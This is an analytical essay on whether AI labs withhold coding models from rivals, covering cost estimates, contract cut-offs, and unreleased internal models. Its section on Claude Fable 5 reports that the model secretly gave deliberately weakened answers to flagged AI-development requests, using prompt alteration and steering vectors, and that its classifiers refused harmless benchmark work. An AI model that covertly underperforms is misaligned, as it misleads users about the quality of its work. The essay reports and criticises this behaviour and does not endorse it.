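Withholding a model doesn't stop researchers, ideas or training data from reaching rivals. Epoch AI points out that researchers have gone from OpenAI to much poorer companies such as Mistral AI, a French developer. They can't take the withheld model with them, but they know what it helped to discover. ChinaTalk adds that ideas can leak at San Francisco house parties, and that labs that are behind can wait a few months and buy the same training data for a fraction of the price.

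The leading labs also gain when staff move between labs. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI thinks the richest labs probably have the best people. So staff moves make any lead harder to keep, but they don't clearly favour the labs that are behind.

### Which rivals lose most

A lab of nearly equal ability, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, loses least when one of the others withholds a model. It has its own coding agent, doesn't need to distil anyone else's, and will probably have a better model soon. If its uplift falls from 1.5 to 1.45, three months of withholding would delay it by less than a week.

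Withholding a model slows labs with few chips more, mostly because they lose material to distil. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. At a lab that small, experiments often have to wait for chips, so even an excellent coding agent might raise research speed only from 1.15 to 1.3 times the baseline. Losing access to the agent for three months would then set the lab back 0.45 months, while losing the material to distil could set it back up to three months.

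A rival that can't afford to run as many copies of the model as the leader does would be at a disadvantage even if the model were on sale. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the leader's advantage from this was perhaps noticeable but would become much more important within a few years. High prices can therefore slow rivals in part, as withholding does, while the leader still earns revenue from the model.

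Academic groups and small developers of open models have no strong coding agent of their own and often buy the best one available. When a lab withholds its new model, they have to use the previous generation. If this reduces their uplift from 1.5 to 1.2, they lose the full 0.9 months of progress in a quarter. But they were never going to overtake a frontier lab, so slowing them down gives the leader almost no advantage.

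Withholding a coding model therefore does the least for a lab that fears its closest rival, and more for one that fears cheap imitators. The fear of imitators has some basis. Axios reported in June 2026 that use of open Chinese models had surged because customers wanted to spend less, and that several of them were among the most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

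### What the leader gives up

Big Technology suggests a different strategy for each of three situations. If one or two labs have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If one lab has a narrow lead, it should withhold its model from rivals. If several labs are tied, competition drives down the price of models, and each lab should sell products built on them. The table adds an illustrative research gain for each case.

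| Situation | Big Technology's advice | Uplifts of leader and rival | Research lead from a 3-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | Sell the model at a high price | 1.5 and 1.1 | 1.2 months |
| Tie | Sell products built on the model | 1.5 and 1.5 | none |
| Narrow lead | Keep the model and build better products | 1.5 and 1.45 | 0.15 months |

A lab with a long lead would slow its rivals most by withholding its model, but it would also earn the most by selling it. When the lead is narrow, withholding has a tiny effect on rivals' research, and the reason Big Technology gives for it is to win customers. Slowing rivals and winning customers also require different decisions about coding products. If a lab stops selling direct access to its model but still uses it in a subscription product such as Claude Code, other companies can't build on the model, but a rival's engineers can still subscribe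 and use it to write research code.

To deny them that as well, the lab would have to leave the model out of its coding products, which are among AI companies' most successful. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which relays an Axios report from November 2026, describes one approach under consideration, in which labs would offer advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would preserve some of the revenue, though the report presents it as a response to safety concerns.

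We can roughly estimate what withholding costs. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If withholding its best model for the whole quarter had lost it 10% of that revenue, the cost would have been $1.16 billion. If this gained it 0.9 months of lead, each month of lead would have cost about $1.3 billion. The table shows how this cost changes with the revenue lost and the rival's uplift, assuming the leader's uplift is 1.5.

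| Revenue lost in the quarter | Rival at 1.2 (0.9 months gained) | Rival at 1.35 (0.45 months) | Rival at 1.45 (0.15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, or $0.58bn | $0.6bn per month | $1.3bn per month | $3.9bn per month |
| 10%, or $1.16bn | $1.3bn per month | $2.6bn per month | $7.7bn per month |
| 30%, or $3.48bn | $3.9bn per month | $7.7bn per month | $23bn per month |

The true cost is a little lower because the lab saves the compute that the lost customers would have used. Anthropic earned $6.84 per dollar of serving compute in the first half of 2026, so losing $1.16 billion of sales would have freed about $170 million of compute. The net loss would have been about $1 billion.

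A lab could instead use the money to speed up its own research. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that research speed rises with compute to the power 0.45. To do 5.4 months' worth of research in a quarter instead of 4.5, a lab would need about 1.5 times its usual research compute. Anthropic spent about $3 billion a quarter on research compute in the first half of 2026, so the extra chips would have cost about $1.5 billion. If the rival's uplift is only 1.2, withholding the model is cheaper. If it is 1.45, the lab could gain the same 0.15 months by spending about $220 million on chips, less than 25% of what withholding would cost. The chips would also put it further ahead of every other competitor. But chips aren't always available at short notice, and Greenblatt's exponent is only a guess.

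### Is 10% a reasonable guess?

Outsiders don't know how much revenue a lab would lose by withholding a model, and there are good arguments for both higher and lower figures. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argued that a lab recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Competitors are already working on their own models before the release, so a delay probably uses up part of this period. If a lab has five months before others match its model and withholds it for three, it loses 60% of its time as the only seller.

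Customers can also leave quickly. Business leaders told Axios that their companies avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch. For the same reason, a lab might win them back when it releases the model. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back can also lose investors and its best researchers. Those losses would be harder to reverse, and losing researchers would damage the lead that withholding was supposed to protect.

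On the other hand, Anthropic didn't have enough chips for all its customers in early 2026. A lab in this position can fill its data centres with paying users of an older model, so withholding the new one costs it only the extra it could have charged, which might be well below 10% of revenue.

The closest thing to evidence is Anthropic's experience with Mythos. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

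This is consistent with the lead calculation, in which withholding a model lengthens the leader's advantage, because Amodei is talking about the time during which customers can't buy anything as good from someone else. That time shrinks while a model is off the market. Anthropic could have lost months of this commercial advantage and still gained on its rivals in research. With uplifts of 1.5 and 1.2, it would have gained 1.2 months of research over the four months if its own staff had used the model throughout. Amodei has an interest in making Anthropic's sacrifices look large, and he didn't say how many months it lost. Still, if a lab's chief executive counts a four-month delay as a loss, he apparently doesn't think slower rivals made up for it.

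### Patel's case that releasing models will stop paying

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the leading lab will lose more and gain less from releasing a model than it does now. He wants a rule to stop labs from responding by keeping their models internal.

His list of the drawbacks of releasing a model begins with work that the lab doesn't need for its own research. Before a release, it has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure access through cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model to make things like slides and animated videos, which is useless for developing the next model. All this takes time away from AI research, and as research speeds up, each lost week sets it back further.

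Patel also expects releasing models to cause political trouble. He thinks AI may be able to do some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two. Each release might then threaten another group of workers and prompt the government to react. A lab that used the same model quietly for research would attract less attention. He acknowledges that the available data don't yet show AI automating such jobs.

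On the benefit side, Patel thinks a lab would earn far more in the long run by being first to build superintelligence than by selling today's models for a few more months. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which he cites a leaked letter to investors from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that training, experiments and this internal use take over 70% of the company's compute. Patel concludes that the labs' real business is self-improving AI, and that they will one day be able to stop serving customers.

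The second number fits the prospectus, which implied a research share of at least 66% in early 2026. Neither number shows that Anthropic could do without its customers. Without revenue, its cash would pay for only about 15 months of its five largest compute contracts at full delivery, with nothing left for salaries.

Revenue also helps a lab get chips. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an August 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses how these companies could outbid everyone else for compute because they earn more from it. A lab that sells only older models earns less from each chip and can offer less for the next one. Suppose it loses $1 billion by withholding a model for a quarter and has to cut research compute by the same amount. With Anthropic's spending and Greenblatt's exponent, it would do about 0.75 months less research.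 That is most of the 0.9 months it had gained on a weak rival, and far more than the 0.15 months it had gained on a strong one.

Patel's argument is more plausible because it doesn't require a lab to stop selling models altogether. Commenters on *Model access for third parties* debated how a lab could keep growing if it never released its best systems. One suggested that it could keep improving the models it already sells and making them cheaper, while reserving the largest new ones for itself. The post's author thought revenue might also grow as more businesses adopted existing models, and that the lab could show investors its unreleased models in private. But he gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last ones on general sale.

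If Patel is right, a lab might stop releasing its best models because releasing them is no longer worth the trouble. Rivals would lose access even if the lab had no wish to slow them.

### What would reverse the conclusion

Given late-2026 prices and the productivity gains from coding models at that time, withholding a coding model from everyone looks like a poor way to stay ahead of a nearly equal rival. It costs billions of dollars for each month of lead and might not work. Several changes would make it attractive.

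The most important would be a much larger difference in uplift. If the leader's model tripled the speed of its research while the rival's own gave an uplift of 1.5, a three-month gap would be worth 4.5 months of research. With $1.16 billion in lost revenue, each month gained would cost about $260 million. A difference of that size might arise if one lab's internal models became far better than its rivals', or if AI research accelerated as forecast above. Outsiders would probably notice late, because they couldn't test the withheld model.

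Withholding a model would also become attractive if the lab didn't need the revenue from it. A government or patient investors might pay for the lab's compute, or the lab might have more customers for its older models than it could serve. And if a lab is already holding a model back for safety reasons, it loses no additional sales in exchange for any effect on rivals.

A lab can also lose less revenue by withholding the model only from its rivals. Suppose a rival employs 1,000 researchers who would each use $600 of the model per working day, roughly what OpenAI's median researcher uses. Over three months, the leader would give up about $38 million in sales. If the rival's uplift fell from 1.5 to 1.2, that would come to $42 million per month of lead, about a thirtieth of the cost of withholding the model from everyone. This assumes the rival can't buy access through somebody else.

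## Refusing competitors as customers, and refusing to help them build models

The leading labs' contracts forbid customers from using their products to build competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms ban using Claude to build a competing product or service, including to train a competing AI model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using a model's output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Google has a similar rule for developers who use Gemini. xAI's terms resemble OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). A lab that wants to keep a coding model from its rivals can therefore enforce its existing terms and keep selling the model to everyone else.

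Distillation is the most obvious way to break these terms, but they seem to cover much more, because code is output too. If a rival's engineer asks a coding agent to repair a crashed training job and then runs the repaired code, she is arguably using output to develop a competing model. Under Anthropic's wording, she probably breaks the terms even if her company never trains a model on the agent's answers. Almost any serious use of Claude by OpenAI's research staff would count as a violation.

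If a rival signs up under its own name, the lab can easily enforce its terms by closing the account or revoking the keys that let the rival's software call the model. If the rival's staff use the model inside another company's product, such as a code editor, the lab needs that company's help. For large resellers, labs often negotiate a separate contract with its own rules. These measures don't stop a developer who uses false accounts or a grey-market reseller, so a lab may also program the product to detect forbidden work. Anthropic did that with Fable 5 in June 2026, after a year of mostly cutting off companies.

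### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of coding software. Windsurf's chief executive complained of getting less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Windsurf's users could still use Claude by connecting their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI deal then collapsed. Another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained direct access to Claude.

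Anthropic was probably protecting Claude Code, its own coding tool. Windsurf also sold a coding tool, and would have become a stronger competitor under OpenAI. Slowing OpenAI's research is an unlikely motive, because OpenAI kept its own account with Anthropic for about two more months.

Anthropic closed OpenAI's account around August 1, 2025, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that labs routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

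This case is closer to ladder-pulling than Windsurf's, since Anthropic objected to a rival's engineers working with Claude but made an exception for testing it. Anthropic may also have worried that OpenAI was studying Claude Code to copy it. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week after the account closed, but the model must have been nearly finished by then, so its release is little evidence of how the closure affected OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers could also switch to the company's own coding agent, Codex.

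xAI had less to fall back on. In January 2026, its employees found that Claude no longer answered them in Cursor, the code editor they used. Tony Wu, one of xAI's co-founders, told them in a message that soon became public that Anthropic was applying the policy to all its major competitors, or so Cursor had told him. He expected xAI's productivity to suffer, but thought that the loss would push the company to build its own coding tools.

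Wu's message is the best evidence that a cut-off hurt a rival. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage when writing to his own staff, but he gave no number and wrote within days of the change, before anyone could have measured the effect. His second prediction also matters to a lab considering such a ban. By August, Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, owned Cursor. SpaceX surely had other reasons to pay $60 billion for it, but a company that has lost access to a supplier's coding tool has one more reason to buy its own.

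Anthropic's later dealings with Musk make its motive harder to infer. Under a May 2026 deal, Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity. A lab determined to hold xAI back would hesitate to pay xAI's owner that much. But the deal also took chips that xAI could have used for its own research.

### Cursor kept OpenAI's models

OpenAI tried to end a supply contract for a similar reason a few months later. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, 2026. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide any new models, including Astra, in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. November 12 was the latest end date OpenAI could offer, though Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*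 notes that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that Musk's SpaceX would respect its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Musk and Altman were also in a long feud, and Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost.

The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the November deadline, then on December 2 announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, by then called Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The agreement includes the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok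 Build*, also describes the deal as a reversal of the August decision.

Even a complete cut-off would have affected Cursor's customers only slightly. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quoted Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Truell had a reason to play down the loss, though. His figure also covers all of Cursor's users, most of whom don't develop AI models, so it doesn't measure how much SpaceX's own researchers relied on OpenAI.

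They may have gone without Astra in Cursor for about three months, if OpenAI kept to its notice from the model's release in early September until the December deal. With the earlier invented uplifts of 1.5 and 1.45, they would have lost less than a week of research.

*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued in September that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's rival to Cursor. The December deal doesn't fit this well, because OpenAI is unlikely to have given Cursor Astra if it had mainly wanted to weaken the company. OpenAI may have been worried about what SpaceX would do with the outputs, and better contract terms settled the matter. Or it may have threatened to leave while the cancellation clause still allowed it to, in order to get those terms. Both explanations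 concern control over OpenAI's models, and neither requires that OpenAI wanted to slow SpaceX's research.

### What Fable 5 would not help with

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and gave selected partners the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are programs that check whether each request involves a forbidden subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists these subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the acceleration of frontier AI development.

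The last classifier was for people building large language models at the frontier. Anthropic's examples of such work were building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and runs the first and largest stage of training), building the infrastructure for spreading a training run across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said the vast majority of AI research would be unaffected.

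If a request triggered one of the other classifiers, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered it and the user was notified. If a request involved frontier development, Fable 5 would answer it itself, but less well than it could, and Anthropic wouldn't tell the user. The passage has since disappeared from the system card, but Willison (2026) preserved it. The methods Anthropic listed included altering the user's prompt before the model processed it and using steering vectors, which change the model's internal calculations as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Another was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights to change what the model does.

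Anthropic reported that early prototypes of these methods made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show signs of apparent distress, although the version of the methods it launched didn't increase those signs.

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits on Fable 5 only when it stopped hiding them, in a notice reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's reasoning was that users who can see when a classifier has caught them can rephrase the request until it gets through. A visible classifier therefore has to block a wider range of requests than a hidden one, so it takes time to build and catches more innocent requests. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly with few false alarms, so it hid the limits.

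This makes technical sense, but it was a bad tradeoff. A user who gets a refusal can switch to another company's model, while one who gets a deliberately poor answer may spend a week following it and then wonder whether other answers were poor too. Hidden interference can therefore leave a rival worse off than if it had never used Claude, and it can do the same to someone who isn't a rival but whom the classifier flags by mistake.

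Researchers protested within hours, and the next day Anthropic reversed its policy of keeping the capability limits covert, though it left the limits in place. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

| | At launch on June 9 | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request in the apps | Fable 5, with reduced ability | Opus 4.8 |
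| What happens to requests from customers' own software | Fable 5 answers, with reduced ability | Anthropic blocks them, unless the developer has set up a fallback model |
| Does the user find out? | No | Yes |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | Wider, because of more false alarms |

There is less evidence about later Claude models. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, released in September, blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, but that statement concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Neither statement establishes whether Anthropic kept the limit on model development.

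### How much a flagged user lost

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is an average over all customers, but the flagged requests were concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they used it ten times as much, the figure would be 3%. Either rate could matter to a team that builds training software full-time.

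After the reversal, a flagged user got Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference in performance between the two models. Anthropic published scores on several coding tests for both models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which a blocked user could have bought instead.

| Coding test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode, hardest tasks | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
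| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on the command line) | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |

On the hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8, but on command-line work the three models scored almost the same. So a flagged engineer would have lost a lot on some jobs and very little on others. These tests cover ordinary software, however, and the models may rank differently on training infrastructure.

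The Terminal-Bench result also shows how easily classifiers catch harmless work. On this standard public test, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over. Without these safeguards, Mythos 5 scored 88%. Anthropic doesn't say which classifier was responsible, but the cybersecurity classifier seems the most likely. Refusals were rarer in everyday use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

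The restriction cost Anthropic very little in sales. If 0.03% of traffic brings in 0.03% of revenue, that is about $3.5 million a quarter at the pace of the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic would keep part of it because flagged users can still pay for Opus. If the limits reduced a rival's uplift from 1.5 to 1.45, each month of lead would cost roughly $23 million. Withholding the model from everyone would cost $7.7 billion per month of lead if it reduced revenue by 10%. The uplift figures are invented, and a lab also loses trust, which is harder to measure in dollars. Still, refusing to help with one kind of work is by far the cheapest way to deny rivals a coding model.

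### Anthropic's reason and the critics

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was uncertain how serious that risk was. In particular, it didn't want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. It argued that using classifiers to enforce the ban in its terms would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

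The argument depends on who those actors are. The written ban on using Claude to build rival models slows only companies that honour their contracts. A developer that ignores the ban can use Fable 5 to gain an advantage over them, which a classifier removes. According to Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries. Account bans hardly work against them.

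Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. His objection is strong because Anthropic said it was concerned about the overall pace of development, which includes its own research. Anthropic was using Mythos 5 internally, so the limits could slow only other people. Howard also thought the limits would concentrate power.

Dean Ball worried more about how the episode would affect the reputation of AI safety. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it lent enormous support to the view that safety had always been an excuse for monopoly. But he also thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing by making the limits visible, and that its other restrictions were crude but basically necessary, according to thezvi.

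Andrew Ng, who led the Google Brain team, appealed to fairness. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding the use of its tools to build competing software, or Google barring people who were building a rival search engine from using its own. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also warned that businesses and governments would now look for AI that no one else could switch off.

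I think Ng's comparison is weaker than it looks, because contracts for online software often forbid customers to build a competing product. But a coding model helps with almost every step of building another model, so the same clause restricts its customers much more. His warning fits xAI's reaction to losing Claude.

Making the limits visible addressed most of Ball's complaint, but not Howard's or Ng's. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes Interconnects, accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, but thought the restriction on AI research was damaging. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve machine learning. Anthropic said such work should be unaffected, though a broader restriction makes mistakes more likely.

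Mowshowitz defended much of the policy. He pointed out that Anthropic was never going to sell everyone an unrestricted Mythos 5, so without the safeguards customers would have had only Opus 4.8, which flagged users got anyway. He also thought a company could legitimately stop competitors from using its best product against it. He suspected that Anthropic's motives were partly competitive and partly about safety, and said that presenting the limits purely as a safety measure had damaged trust. He saw a tension between Anthropic's judgments that Mythos 5 was well short of automating AI research and that it was useful enough for such research that rivals shouldn't have it. Both judgments can be true, because a tool can save engineers a lot of time without replacing them.

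### Judging the motive for the Fable 5 limits

Fable 5 had a separate classifier for distillation, so concern about copying can't explain its restriction on frontier development, though it might explain a ban on a company. The restriction was aimed at customers who wanted help with their work, which is what a rival's engineers want from a coding agent. Anthropic also calls these limits "competitive use safeguards" in one section heading of the system card, but that may just be shorthand for the clause in its terms, so I wouldn't give it much weight.

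Safety and self-interest both give a lab reason to refuse to help a careless rival, but they lead to different policies towards a careful one. If Anthropic were worried only about developers without adequate safeguards, it could let others apply for an exemption. It planned to do this for biology, where vetted users would get Mythos 5's full abilities through a trusted-access programme, but it describes no such exemption from its limits on AI development. There may be a good reason for the difference, since another lab's future safeguards are harder to check than a biologist's credentials, and helping even a careful lab would speed up AI overall, but a company protecting its lead would set the same limits.

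Fable 5 comes closest to ladder-pulling of all these cases. Anthropic said openly that it didn't want to speed up other frontier developers, and it kept the same abilities for its own research. It may have believed this made the world safer, but a good motive doesn't change the classification under the definition used here, because Anthropic meant to keep others from advancing as fast as they could have with the model.

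### No measurement of harm to a rival

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much any of these refusals slowed a rival's research. Wu predicted a loss at xAI without giving its size. Truell's 5% is a share of Cursor's traffic and Anthropic's 0.03% is a share of requests, so neither measures a slowdown in research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than those of all developers together, but this doesn't prove that refusals slowed the other labs, because the labs also differ in chips, staff and earlier results.

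A before-and-after comparison would be difficult even with a rival's internal data. Anthropic changed the Fable 5 limits within days, and later in June it switched the model off for everyone after the US government restricted its export. Rivals were also releasing new models of their own, which would make a small loss hard to see.

An experiment would be more informative. A lab could give its engineers the same set of broken training jobs, let half of them use Fable 5 and the other half Opus 4.8 or the lab's own model, and compare the hours each group needed. That would at least show how much the restriction slows the tasks it was designed for. Converting those hours into months of lead would also require knowing how much of the rival's research was held up by that kind of work and how much by a shortage of chips.

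## Models used inside the labs before or instead of release

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that their staff could use but customers couldn't. Some reached the public within weeks or months, but Anthropic had no plans to release one it called Model 2. The table shows the publicly known dates.

| Model | First internal use | Limited release | General release | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
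| GPT-4 | Not public; training ended in August 2022 | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 | About 7 months from the end of training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not public; training took place in early 2024 | None known | June 2024 | About 2 to 5 months from training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None; Fable 5 was the nearest equivalent | 15 weeks to Fable 5 |
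| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not public | June 9, 2026 (Mythos 5) | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | Not public |
| Model 2 | Not public; by July 15, 2026 | None | None planned | Open |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public; by August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | In the days that followed | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public; by late September 2026 | None known | Planned for October, then shelved | Open |

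Mythos Preview is the only model here with a published start date, which Anthropic gave in its system card. For the other 2026 models, the best available evidence shows only that each existed by a certain date. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August risk report covers the period up to July 15, so the company had Model 2 by then. OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra on August 7, so its staff must already have had the model.

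The date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also uncertain. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier. If he meant the updated version of October 2024 rather than the original, the gap between training and release was 6 to 9 months.

The gaps before release don't seem to be getting longer. GPT-4 reached the public about seven months after its training ended, twice the 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. But these two gaps are measured from different starting points, and one 2026 model with a published start date isn't enough to test for a trend. An average of past gaps would also leave out models that were never released.

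A lab's lead may depend less on how long its staff use one model before release than on how soon afterward they have a better one. On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5 to the public, with extra safeguards. Its staff had Model 2 by July 15 at the latest, so customers were level with them for five weeks at most. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, and five days later it announced a mathematical proof made with a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

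Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, asks whether a private lead like this grows faster than it spreads to competitors. If each unreleased model helps build the next one before competitors have caught up with the last, a public release doesn't close the gap. Liberty admits the dates may not fit this account, since OpenAI may have built the mathematics model without Astra's help. He also thinks a company can get more from a slightly weaker model than a rival gets from a stronger one if it uses its model better.

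### Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review of the model's behavior. The company held the review, its first of this kind, to get some assurance that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. On April 7, it announced that it would give the model to selected partners but not to the public. Its staff kept using Mythos Preview and, according to another Anthropic document from that time, gave it more autonomy than they had given any earlier model.

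Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because the model was too good at hacking. In a test of exploiting weaknesses in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, and that most of the successes relied on two bugs that had already been fixed. But Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious bugs in widely used software, and that 99% of them were still open to attack. That is a good reason to give the software's maintainers a head start on fixing them.

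About 50 organisations got access to Mythos Preview. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, worked directly with Anthropic in Project Glasswing. Anthropic donated $100 million in usage credits, and its terms allowed the partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Google, for example, could use it to look for security flaws in its browser but not to fix a training run.

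In the system card, Anthropic says it decided against a general release "largely" because of the model's hacking abilities, which leaves room for other reasons. A footnote adds that the company's own safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require the decision. This is weaker evidence against the safety explanation than it may seem, because the risk assessments under that policy concentrate on misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, thezvi (2026) called it odd that hacking still wasn't among the core threats. If the policy doesn't treat hacking as a core threat, it would be unlikely to require Anthropic to withhold a model for its hacking abilities.

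Anthropic sold weaker models before it released a Mythos-level model to the public. Opus 4.8, released on May 28, didn't advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model, according to its system card. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, on June 9. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview, and the company described the model underlying Fable 5 as only modestly better on tests related to autonomous work.

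The public lost access again on June 12 because of the US export restrictions, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Anthropic later restored both models.

The 15 weeks probably overstate how long Anthropic's staff had a much better model than everyone else. According to Epoch AI, the early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. If the same was true of coding, Anthropic's researchers had little advantage over people with GPT-5.5 until they got the stronger version, on a date that isn't public. With the earlier invented uplifts of 1.5 and 1.2, Anthropic would have gained 1.0 month of research counting from February 24, or 0.6 months counting from April 7. Either gain would count as ladder-pulling by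 its effect, whatever Anthropic intended.

### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its risk report of August 14, 2026. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that the data was for training AI.

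Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) gives a different reason, that Anthropic hadn't finished its usual pre-release tests. Both could be true, because a company has little reason to finish release tests on a model it won't release. Anthropic's own statement is better evidence of why it didn't release the model.

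The report also mentions a Model 1, which was about as good as Mythos 5, but Anthropic didn't expect to deploy it widely, even internally. This supports the claim that Anthropic trains models it never means to sell. Model 2 differs from that kind of experiment because of its heavy internal use.

How much rivals missed by not having Model 2, which Anthropic kept to itself, depends on the test. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on AECI, the index that METR later used to measure Anthropic's acceleration, and thezvi equates that lead with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, scored 50.3%, below the 54.8% of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Model 2 was thus especially good at the work that matters most to a rival lab.

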